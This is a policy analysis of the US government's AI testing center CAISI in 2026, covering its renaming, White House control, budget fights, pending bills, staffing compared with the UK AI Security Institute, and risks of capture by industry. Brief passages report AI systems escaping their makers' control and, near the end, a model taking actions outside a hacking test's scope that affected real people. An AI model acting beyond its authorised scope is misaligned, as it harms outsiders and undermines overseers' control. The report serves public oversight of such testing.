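### Super Intelligence

The center got its third name because President Trump disliked the word "artificial". He had complained about it since July 2025, and on September 19, 2026 he opened an online poll on alternatives. Three days later he told the United Nations that American documents would say "Super Intelligence". He made the change official on September 29 with an order that the executive branch no longer acknowledge the old term. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces these steps. By September 30, NIST had updated *Super intelligence* (2017), its general page on AI.

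Only the center's name changed, and the center still tests the same commercial models. Someone new to the name might think the center studies only superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

Two other steps that autumn may matter more. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises. Biden's voluntary commitments were no more binding, but under them companies were to share details with the new institute. CAISI would be an obvious choice to monitor the new pact, because it has agreements with the companies and staff who know their models, but no public document has given it that job.

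Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports. The Force is meant to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine. Trump has also asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

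The same month, the president made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate the government's work on AI. In the spring, the National Cyber Director's office had proposed a testing center under the director of national intelligence, and Commerce officials had resisted. CAISI stayed in the Commerce Department, but the intelligence director now has a coordinating role over the departments in that dispute.

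These steps didn't formally alter CAISI's mandate, but they increased the number of people with some claim to direct the center. By mid-October, those people included Lutnick, Raman, Kratsios, Cairncross and Clayton, while the NSA's director made the decisions on hacking.

### Who does the center answer to?

On October 12 The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On November 8 the Associated Press cited two anonymous former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The two reports may describe the same arrangement at different stages. Officially, the center remains part of NIST and the Commerce Department.

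Critics fear that politics will now shape decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials will soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, who works on AI at the Federation of American Scientists, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out the policy. Events earlier in the year give the critics some support. The Post reported that the White House had removed a director because of his former employer. Cairncross had also helped stop CAISI's public reports, and under the October plan he would supervise some of its senior staff.

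Others think the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, which Congress has so far given sparingly. The coordination problems the White House cited were real. In May the center had signed agreements with three companies, but its parent department then took down the announcement. Advocates of stronger testing, including Fist and colleagues, had also asked for more direct access to the top of government.

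In Britain, Burnham moved UK AISI into his own department and later made its directors' warning public. Being closer to the head of government gave the institute more influence without silencing it. The American center also moved closer to the president, but officials had already restricted what it could publish, so the public cannot tell whether its advice has carried more weight or been altered.

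A formal transfer would at least have produced a document setting out duties and limits, which Congress could examine. An informal arrangement leaves it unclear who is responsible. When Budd wanted CAISI to publish again, he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios at the White House. Seven weeks later, Khanna sent his questions about the missing reports to Lutnick, whose department still employs the staff.

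## Why has support in Congress not given the US center a secure budget or a law of its own?

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to put CAISI into law. A month later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same committee that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". But Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In early December the center still had no law of its own.

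### Three years at $10 million

Congress funds CAISI through appropriations, one fiscal year at a time. In a statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations act, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, with "up to $10,000,000" going to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The statement sets no minimum for CAISI. Agencies usually follow such statements, although they are not part of the law.

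CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies update their technology. IFP spreads the loan over 2025 and 2026, so its $15 million figure for 2026 includes part of it. The fund made the loan before the AI Action Plan, for the narrower purpose of testing models and helping agencies adopt AI safely. Unless NIST replaced the loan, CAISI began fiscal 2027 with a third less money than it had the year before.

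| Fiscal year | Appropriation for CAISI | From the loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | None | $10 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | About $5 million | About $15 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million | Up to $15 million |
| 2027, as the administration requested | $27 million to $28 million | None | $27 million to $28 million |
| 2027, under stopgap funding | About $10 million a year | None | About $10 million a year |

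### The request for 2027

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to increase CAISI's funding, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million according to NIST officials (Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*). *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for the hearing with Kratsios, puts the new total at $27 million.

Both figures come from the same request. It adds $17.0 million to NIST's AI work, of which $16.053 million would expand CAISI and $0.947 million would adjust existing costs. Adding the whole $17.0 million to CAISI's $11 million gives $28 million, and adding only the expansion gives $27 million. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what CAISI would gain. The $11 million starting figure is $1 million above the appropriation, perhaps because NIST counts some of its other AI money.

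About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems, and $5 million would go to "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models". Two months after requesting this money, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, so a member of Congress could fairly ask how the $5 million would now be used.

The administration proposed this increase while requesting only $853.9 million for NIST as a whole, 54 percent less than the $1,847.1 million Congress had provided for 2026. That percentage exaggerates the cut, because the 2026 total included $663 million for projects that members of Congress had selected themselves, many of them outside NIST. Without those projects, the cut is 28 percent, and more than half of it would come from closing the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that helps small manufacturers.

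The request would cut the laboratory budget, which pays for CAISI, by $115 million, or 14 percent. Since AI would gain $17 million, other laboratory work would lose about $132 million, including $28 million from quantum research and $19 million from biotechnology. Members of Congress who wanted to protect those fields had a reason to reject the request that included CAISI's increase.

### What the House and Senate did with it

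The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would keep the manufacturing network at $175 million. It would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, which the committee's Democrats say is $119 million less than in 2026. The laboratory total is about $4 million less than the administration requested, so fully funding CAISI's increase would require deeper cuts to other laboratory work than the administration proposed. NIST's summary of the House bill has no separate line for CAISI.

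The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published the text of its bill on November 12, six weeks after the fiscal year began. The summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI among the fields it would support, but gives no amount for CAISI. The House total is $1.3 billion with members' projects and about $1.03 billion without them, so the totals do not show which chamber would give the laboratories more.

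The stopgap funding that has kept the government open expires on December 11, according to the University of Washington, and appropriators hoped to finish the 2027 bills by then. Some Democrats, whose party will control Congress from January, wanted to focus on ending the war with Iran before agreeing to any final deal. CAISI's budget may therefore depend on a dispute unrelated to AI.

### What $26 million or $84 million would buy

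IFP published its cost model before Congress had settled any of this. It estimated the staff needed for each task in the AI Action Plan and in Commerce Secretary Lutnick's 2025 announcement of the renamed center. It consulted people at evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI.

The model assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover other employment costs, which gives about $350,000. The multiplier is based on the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries. IFP then adds 10 percent for overheads, followed by 10 percent of the new total for contracts and grants and 8 percent of it for computing power.

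| Task | Limited center, $26 million a year | Fully equipped center, $84 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Core tests of new American and foreign models for hacking, weapons, propaganda and backdoors | A wider set of tests, run more often |
| Following foreign AI | Basic research on how other countries use AI | Work with intelligence agencies on what to collect |
| Sharing warnings | Little part in a planned network through which banks and utilities would report AI-enabled attacks | Help in setting up the network and analysing its reports |
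| Standards and industry | Two meetings a year and a small team for international standards | Larger teams, and work on incident response and the theft of AI technology |
| Outside researchers | No hackathons or joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | A small team for both |

The administration's $27 million request is therefore close to the budget of IFP's limited center. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

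In the $84 million version, the four main areas of work cost $52 million, nearly half of it for developing tests and standards. The other $32 million covers support staff, overheads, contracts and computing. IFP's percentages imply roughly 180 staff at $84 million and fewer than 60 at $26 million. The larger center would have a little under $6 million for computing power, enough for a great deal of routine testing but not for training large models. UK AISI reported a cost of $85 for one attempt at a simulated network attack with a leading closed model, and at that price the computing budget would buy about 67,000 attempts.

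The assumption about pay is weak. IFP admits that using one salary for everybody overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior technical staff. A center that hired mostly senior people would need more money or have fewer testers.

IFP's estimate that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's share is also uncertain. UK AISI's £66 million is about 0.005 percent of Britain's roughly £1.3 trillion in public spending. The same share of the roughly $7 trillion in US federal spending would be about $350 million. IFP may have counted other British spending, such as computing power. On either calculation, $84 million is well below the British level.

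Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the House bill on CAISI, thinks the center will need "closer to $100 million a year". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, also supports building government expertise. Its staff are working on recommendations for a federal framework that, among other things, "builds strategic awareness of AI in government". Egan and colleagues want something similar, but supporting this aim does not commit anyone to a particular budget.

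### What a law would protect

The Commerce Department created the center on its own authority, so a commerce secretary can rename it, change its job or close it without asking Congress. Lutnick renamed it and changed its job in 2025. A statute would limit what later secretaries could do, but how much depends on its wording.

Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, renaming the body again. As drafted in June, it would require the center to evaluate American and foreign frontier systems, reach voluntary agreements with developers, and help NIST develop voluntary standards. The center would have no power to regulate. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

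That sum is lower than the administration's request for 2027. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and offered, but then withdrew, an amendment raising it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, supported a higher figure but did not want the funding question to "undermine future progress on the bill". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the amendment.

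If the bill had been law in 2025 and 2026, Lutnick would have needed a new law to rename the center or formally move it out of NIST. But the bill would let the commerce secretary appoint the director without fixing a term, so it would not have protected Collin Burns or Chris Fall. It also would not have stopped the White House from asking staff to report to it informally.

The bill would have given CAISI a stronger position when Trump's June order put the NSA in charge of testing AI models' hacking ability. It requires any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies to include CAISI's director, and lets the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. These provisions would not guarantee CAISI the lead role.

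The bill would protect publication only weakly. The director "may" publish evaluations, so the decision would legally be the director's, but a director whom the secretary can dismiss is unlikely to defy the White House. Information from a developer would also stay confidential unless the developer agreed to release it. CAISI could freely publish results for a Chinese model that anyone can download, but an American company might be able to block any results that relied on its own information. The rule would encourage companies to cooperate, but it could also keep CAISI's public reports mostly about Chinese models.

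The protection would also be temporary, because the law would expire five years after enactment. If it were enacted in December 2026, it would end two months into the last fiscal year for which it authorises money. The bill also invites the secretary to study whether CAISI should leave NIST or become a separate agency within the Commerce Department, which suggests its supporters have not settled where the center belongs.

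Democratic representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) would give the center a legal basis for six years but authorise funding only for 2027, at $10 million. Unlike Obernolte's draft, it would apply scientific integrity rules to the center and let staff and members of the public report violations anonymously. In the Senate, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would also establish the center, under the name Lutnick gave it. The two chambers would have to agree on a single text, including the center's name.

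### Bills that would add powers

Other bills would combine government expertise with rules for companies. On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would put CAISI into law, add safety provisions for frontier models, and override many state AI laws for three years. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions. That is five times the amount in a separate bill that Obernolte's committee advanced later that month.

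In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much harsher law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) calls the new agency a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

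A department like this would need far more technical capacity than CAISI has. It would have to decide whether a system matched human thinking "across a broad range of domains", and the pause would last until it could review models. If it struggled to find testers, the pause would last longer, so even the department's opponents would benefit from it being competent. But the proposal also gives them a reason to distrust any expansion of CAISI, which they may see as a first step towards the department.

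### What has held up the money and the bills

The annual budget cycle has made it hard for CAISI to grow even when Congress agrees. The 2026 appropriations act passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, but Trump signed it only on January 23, 2026, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. By then, nearly a third of the fiscal year was over. For 2027, Federal Budget IQ predicted in June that a stopgap would hold agencies at 2026 levels until at least early December. CAISI cannot safely hire the 34 additional people the administration wants for NIST's AI work when it does not know whether it will be able to pay them.

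CAISI also competes for money in a part of the budget that the House wants to cut. Its funding comes from a bill that also covers the Census Bureau, the patent office and the weather agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Although CAISI works on national security, its money counts as nondefence spending. The House bills for 2027 would reduce nondefence spending and increase defence spending, which includes the NSA's budget because the agency belongs to the Defense Department, according to the American Action Forum's *A FY 2027 Appropriations Progress Report*.

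Congress protected NIST from a deep cut for 2026. The administration had asked for $325 million less than the year before, but a House panel proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, according to MeriTalk. For 2027, however, the House committee accepted the full proposed cut to NIST's laboratories and cut about $4 million more.

The dispute over state laws affects the bills more than the budget. Technology companies would gain from a single national rulebook, while people who want strict rules value state laws such as California's. A safety group told Roll Call that the June draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A supporter of CAISI may oppose the draft because it would override state laws. Someone who mainly wants that override has a reason not to pass the CAISI bill separately, because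 popular provisions make the larger package easier to pass. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since Obernolte's separate bill would not override any state law and has not become law either.

Rivalry between agencies has made CAISI's job harder to define. Three weeks after Trump gave the NSA the lead on hacking, the House committee advanced a bill that would have CAISI evaluate the same danger in both classified and unclassified tests. The two arrangements could work together, with CAISI testing more models and the NSA handling the most secret work. But members of Congress who believe the NSA is already doing the job may see less reason to fund CAISI. Commerce and White House officials have not given lawmakers a consistent account of which agency does what.

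The current bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and the House Science Committee would have to repeat its unanimous vote. Democratic control could help, since Lofgren has backed a larger budget, but a new majority would also have its own priorities. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September.

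### Do cheap and popular measures pass easily?

In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including universities, software companies and AI safety groups, asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and its AI work, though several of them disagree about how dangerous AI is. CAISI still does not have a larger budget, which suggests that low cost and wide support are not enough.

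The agreement was mostly that the center should exist. The letter asked for an increase but named no amount for CAISI, and the committee reached unanimity partly by postponing the question of funding. Proposed budgets range from Lieu's $10 million to Obernolte's $100 million. People who think AI is an ordinary technology may be content with a small center, while those who expect severe danger may regard $20 million as nearly useless.

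A measure that costs little can also get less attention from lawmakers. For 2026, Congress put $663 million into NIST's budget for projects its members had selected, about 66 times as much as it gave CAISI. The House bill kept full funding for the manufacturing network, which the administration wanted to close. The projects and the network bring visible benefits to members' own states, while few voters would notice if CAISI tested more models. One agency's budget is limited evidence of how Congress behaves in general, but it shows that a shortage of money was not the main obstacle.

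The EPIC Act, another example, would create a non-profit foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST, including CAISI, with fellowships and joint projects. Members introduced it in the previous Congress and again in this one, but it had not passed when IFP recommended it in 2026. By contrast, Congress passed CAISI's $10 million by huge margins as a small part of a bill it needed to keep several departments running. Wide support seems to have protected the center's existing budget but has not given lawmakers a reason to spend scarce time enlarging it.

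The administration could have raised CAISI's budget without waiting for Congress. IFP says about 70 percent of NIST's main research account is flexible, and that the Commerce Department has a separate fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. But if the House's cut became law and NIST also moved money internally to raise CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million, NIST's other laboratory programmes would lose about 23 percent of their 2026 funding.

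## Can governments hire and keep people who understand frontier models?

A bigger budget would do little for CAISI if it could not find people to hire. Governments have hired some AI specialists at well below market pay. How long those people stay is less clear, because neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to publish a turnover rate.

### Why the usual offer fails

The ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive total compensation of twice the cap for most government workers, which would be about $390,000. Special rules let agencies pay some senior scientists more, but the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the practical ceiling at around $250,000,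 a fraction of what a typical AI specialist can earn in industry.

Government recruitment is also slow. In the AI industry, candidates normally start work within a week of applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates hiring in the British civil service, where departments must normally run a fair and open competition for each post. A candidate may accept a company's offer before a government panel has met.

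Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at UK AISI, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that standardised panels, and recruitment that hides candidates' names, can make it harder to spot niche technical talent. One likely reason is that the best evidence of a researcher's skill is often published work, which carries the researcher's name.

American rules create a similar problem. A NIST advert for a technical post at CAISI classifies the job as information technology. Applicants must show IT-related experience in four general skills, including customer service. They can't use their education to qualify, so a doctorate in machine learning counts only through the work experience that came with it. Their résumés can't exceed two pages.

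Wallich adds that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff in Britain. Civil servants usually have to manage people to earn more, which doesn't suit an engineer who wants to keep building tests.

Security clearance also limits what people can do after they are hired. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* says that the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. But the common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. An expert who has just moved from San Francisco may therefore be unable to join the classified discussions where officials most need advice.

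In the United States, politics makes the job riskier to take, as the threat of dismissals at NIST in 2025 and the removal of Collin Burns in 2026 showed. According to the NIST advert, recruits may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which their employment ends unless they receive written certification that keeping them advances the public interest. Officials may consider the agency's needs as well as the person's performance, so someone who does the work well could still lose the job.

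### How many people the two bodies have

The UK's AI Security Institute has about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical, according to its June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*. The rest work on policy, national security, operations and delivery. The institute describes its technical group as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security.

There is no comparable public figure for CAISI. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff, which would give CAISI fewer than about 67. IFP's cost assumptions imply that each employee costs about $450,000 a year, including overheads, contracts and computing. At that rate, CAISI's 2026 funding of roughly $15 million would support about 33 people, and its $10 million appropriation alone would support about 22. CAISI may employ more people than this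 by paying them less or borrowing them from elsewhere. Neither method shows how many of its staff are technical.

CAISI is small but has recruited well-known researchers. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many people regard the center's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. But a small team can examine less. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is only rough evidence of each body's work, because developers choose what to put in those documents, and CAISI had found serious faults in an OpenAI product the year before.

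### What Britain did differently

In 2024 UK AISI asked the Civil Service Commission for a faster way to hire. British law lets the commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The commission tried class approvals, which *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (Civil Service Commission, 2025) defines as permission to make several such appointments under set conditions before the department has identified the people. The institute therefore did not need a separate approval for each recruit.

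The conditions covered the type of role and the method of selection, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The commission first allowed a small number of appointments, monitored them, and then raised the limit. It has since extended the approach to other organisations. Hiring without open competition makes it easier to favour people the existing staff already know, which is a danger in a small field. The interviews and reporting were meant to limit that danger.

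The institute also pays researchers more than the civil service scale allows by adding a "technical allowance" to their base salary. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for researchers, offers £65,000 to £145,000 in total. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base, so it is worth about £21,600 a year instead of the £42,000 it would be on the whole salary. A senior researcher can still earn more than £100,000, the bottom of the pay range for the institute's director.

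These salaries have risen little. The Stack reported that the institute's first adverts, in 2023, offered £85,000 to £135,000, so the top salary has gone up about 7 percent in roughly three years. At $1.35 to the pound, today's top of £145,000 is about $196,000, almost exactly the maximum on the ordinary US scale. Pay alone therefore can't explain why Britain has built the larger team, although CAISI probably has to compete with higher offers near its offices in Washington and San Francisco.

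UK AISI offers other things that researchers value, such as plenty of computing power and the chance to study several companies' models before release. They can publish their work and choose research that has no commercial use. The institute also provides operational staff to reduce their administrative work, and tries to work more like a start-up than a government department.

The institute does not fully control this offer, because its early access to models depends on the goodwill of others. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts a report that the White House had asked American companies in September to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days. A longer interruption would have weakened one of the main reasons for a researcher to accept lower pay.

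### Geoffrey Irving's two years

Geoffrey Irving agreed in December 2023 to leave Google DeepMind for the institute and started work there in April 2024. He became its chief scientist. In May 2026 he announced that he would leave for family reasons and move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he planned to start an alignment research non-profit. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) calls the job his favourite to date and says he will continue to advise the institute.

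Irving had expected to give up technical safety research when he joined, because he thought most of it was easier inside an AI company. He now calls that "a bad take". Some work needs a company's full access to its models, but he thinks safety teams inside companies pursue a fairly narrow range of ideas, partly because of groupthink. He also found that government friction had eased in many ways, because good results had earned the institute more freedom to work differently.

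His account also shows how a technical job in government can change. At first, about 80 percent of his technical advice concerned the narrow subject of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Later, about 80 percent of it was spread across most of the institute's research teams. Someone in that position is hard to replace with a good specialist, because much of their value comes from knowing the whole organisation and the officials it serves.

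When Irving wrote this, he was recruiting for the institute and urging experienced researchers to apply for his job, so he had reason to present the institute favourably. But his explanation for leaving is specific, and nothing public contradicts it.

### What is known about turnover

Other senior people have left or reduced their role. According to the Cabinet Office, Jade Leung gave up full-time work because of personal circumstances when she became vice-chair. The institute's careers page lists Yarin Gal as a former research director. Wallich now works at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit that trains AI safety researchers. In October the AI Security Institute's job board still listed an opening for a research director.

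These anecdotes about well-known people don't show how many ordinary testers leave each year or where they go. People who leave on good terms may also be more willing to write about it. In the US, ABC News reports that CAISI "has experienced departures" but gives no number. The center's changes of director show unstable leadership, but not whether its testers left too.

There is better evidence that the British institute worries about keeping staff. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* advertises a post devoted to pay and retention, and describes these as top priorities for the institute's director and chief technical officer. The post is some evidence that the institute already has difficulty keeping staff, although it may be intended to prevent a problem.

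To maintain a technical staff of 100, an institute must hire 50 people a year if they stay two years on average, and 25 if they stay four. Each new hire also needs time to learn the tests and, where the work is secret, to get clearance.

The fast hiring routes make this harder because the jobs they offer are less permanent. The Civil Service Commission describes exceptional appointments as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period", and the CAISI advert says the appointment may be extended up to four years without further competition. A researcher who wants to spend a career in public service may have to compete again for a job they already do.

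### How CAISI recruits

The US center has some of the same flexibility. It advertised its technical post under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency with a severe shortage of candidates hire without rating and ranking applicants or applying the usual preference for military veterans. IFP says CAISI could pay senior researchers above the ordinary cap through NIST's authority to create senior scientific posts, or through the excepted service, a group of federal jobs outside the standard competitive system.

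The US has a smaller pool of candidates than Britain in one respect, because NIST requires US citizenship for a CAISI research scientist post and many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad.

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 call for experts, invited people to become federal employees, come as guest researchers, or work with the center through a non-profit. CAISI wanted software engineers and AI researchers, as well as biologists, hackers and measurement specialists. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) covered the call the following March and described the center as expanding its work. There is no public figure for how many people the call brought in.

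The call described CAISI as "a startup within government", much as UK AISI describes itself. But since then, researchers who would take a pay cut to publish and influence policy have had more reason to hesitate. In June, officials told the center to pause its public reports, and Transformer found that the center's tests seemed to have little influence on the government's decisions about Anthropic's models that summer.

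### Borrowing and buying expertise

An agency that can't hire enough people can borrow them. IFP suggests that CAISI could use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which allows temporary exchanges with bodies such as universities, or take staff whom other agencies lend without charge. IFP calls these piecemeal solutions that would not be enough even for its limited $26 million version of the center. Borrowed staff also stay only temporarily, and their employers can recall them during the same emergency in which CAISI needs them.

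CAISI can also pay outsiders to do some of the work. IFP's $84 million budget implies about $7 million a year for contracts and grants, to bring in specialists without hiring them permanently. This makes sense for tasks that come up rarely, such as one that needs a protein chemist for two months.

By working with Scale AI on the DualChem questions, CAISI got a large benchmark without hiring the chemists who wrote it. But much of the practical knowledge, such as which questions proved faulty and why models failed them, probably built up at Scale AI. The work also took 20 months, and a ready-made test can't be adapted quickly when a surprising model appears.

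An agency that hires contractors also needs its own experts to write a sensible specification, notice weak work and explain the results to a minister. A contractor may work for the companies whose models the government is testing. Scale, for instance, also produces training data for AI.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a national AI laboratory to support the Commerce Department. The laboratory could do some of this work outside the ordinary federal hiring rules, and its staff could stay together from one project to the next, which would provide more continuity than a series of contracts. CAISI would still need people who understood the laboratory's findings well enough to question them.

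### Moving between government and AI companies

Many of the best-known people in both bodies came from AI companies. Leung and Christiano came from OpenAI, where Leung led the governance team, and Irving came from Google DeepMind. They brought recent knowledge of how developers train models, which governments can hardly get any other way because companies build most models. The White House reportedly objected to Burns's time at Anthropic. If officials generally treat experience at an AI company as a disqualification, they exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best.

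Staff moving from government to companies can help too. Former government testers know what evaluators need and can persuade their new colleagues to provide it. But they also know how the tests work and where they are weak. Secrecy rules can protect a private set of questions, but former staff will still know how the agency approaches testing. Staff who hope to work for a developer may also be reluctant to criticise it, which is one way an industry can capture its examiners. Under the CAISI advert, recruits must disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards, which may reveal shareholdings but not hopes of working for a developer.

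Irving, Wallich and Leung do not fit the simplest version of this worry. Two went to non-profits, and the third took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution while continuing to advise the government. Three people are too few to show a pattern, though. Moves out of government probably do the most good when people later return or keep advising it, and the most harm when an agency loses several senior people at once and has nobody to train their successors.

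### Can AI tools do the work instead?

Software already does part of the testing. UK AISI created Inspect, a free set of tools for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use it. These groups can spend less time building their own basic tools. CAISI's call for experts lists automated attacks on AI agents and automated scoring, in which one model grades another's answers.

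IFP expects the need for engineers to be greatest at the beginning, because once they have built a set of tests, they can move to other work, such as running them. Fewer of them can move if the tests go out of date quickly, as many biology benchmarks already have. IFP also says many more staff could still be useful for some problems, such as finding backdoors, because nobody yet has a reliable method.

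Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluating a model takes 100 hours of staff time. Running the tasks and marking the answers takes 60 hours, and choosing the tests, improving the setup and investigating strange results takes 40. Tools that remove nine tenths of the first job reduce the total to 46 hours. If the agency then has to test two models instead of one, it needs 92 hours, almost as many as before.

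Automated marking also creates work, because somebody has to check a sample by hand. The marking model may accept a convincing but wrong answer, especially if it makes the same mistakes as the model it is marking. CAISI is studying how far to trust this method. If tools improve enough to do much of the remaining 40 hours of work as well, an agency could manage with a much smaller team, but it would then depend on companies' tools to judge those same companies' products.

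For now, automation mostly replaces routine work, which junior staff can do. Governments find it hardest to hire people who can design a new test, recognise a misleading result and advise a minister. An agency that stopped recruiting juniors because software could run its tests would save money at first but have fewer people to promote when someone like Irving left.

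## Could government expertise be wasted, captured or misused?

A government can hire excellent testers and still waste or misuse their work. Critics who expect AI to be fairly safe fear that official testers will bring heavy regulation, while those who expect disaster fear that testers will help politicians avoid regulating at all.

### Findings that nobody acts on

People who fear a catastrophe often think governments already know enough but are unwilling to act, so another evaluation only adds to the warnings that leaders have ignored. Recent events partly support this view. After UK AISI's directors warned in November 2026 that AI could outrun human control, the prime minister sought an international agreement but proposed no law. CAISI measured how easily attackers could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models, but nobody has named an export control or a federal purchase that changed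 as a result.

The best reply is that evidence can make leaders willing to act. In January 2025 President Trump scrapped the rule that made developers report their safety tests. In June 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview alarmed his officials, he asked companies to submit their strongest hacking models for review. But Anthropic had held the model back from general release because of the danger, so officials would have heard about it without government testers. The episode shows that a striking capability can change a president's mind, but it doesn't show that government testing changed his.

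The objection is strongest for people who think the risk is high, because the responses they want, such as slowing development, need a political decision. It is much weaker if the risk is low, because many of the benefits then come from routine fixes. For example, OpenAI fixed the faults that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, without needing a political decision.

### Testers who need the companies' goodwill

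UK AISI and CAISI get unreleased models because companies choose to provide them, and many of the two bodies' best-known staff used to work for those companies. A tester in this position may be lenient with a developer for fear of losing access to its next model.

The best evidence against this worry is a case in which UK AISI embarrassed a company it depended on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions outside the scope of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The report also embarrassed the institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice then.

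But one case is weak evidence, and the harm to outsiders would have made this one hard to hide. CAISI's record is less reassuring because nearly all its detailed public reports since 2025 have been about Chinese models. Officials, rather than companies, may be the reason it has published so little detail about other models, but outsiders cannot tell which.

Testers can also come to share a company's assumptions, even if they hide nothing. As a partial remedy, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has worked on METR's investigations, suggests in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators publish their evidence and methods so that outsiders can spot an overly friendly evaluator. Her reason is that outside scientists would suffer from a loss of control over AI but have less to gain than company staff from developing it faster.

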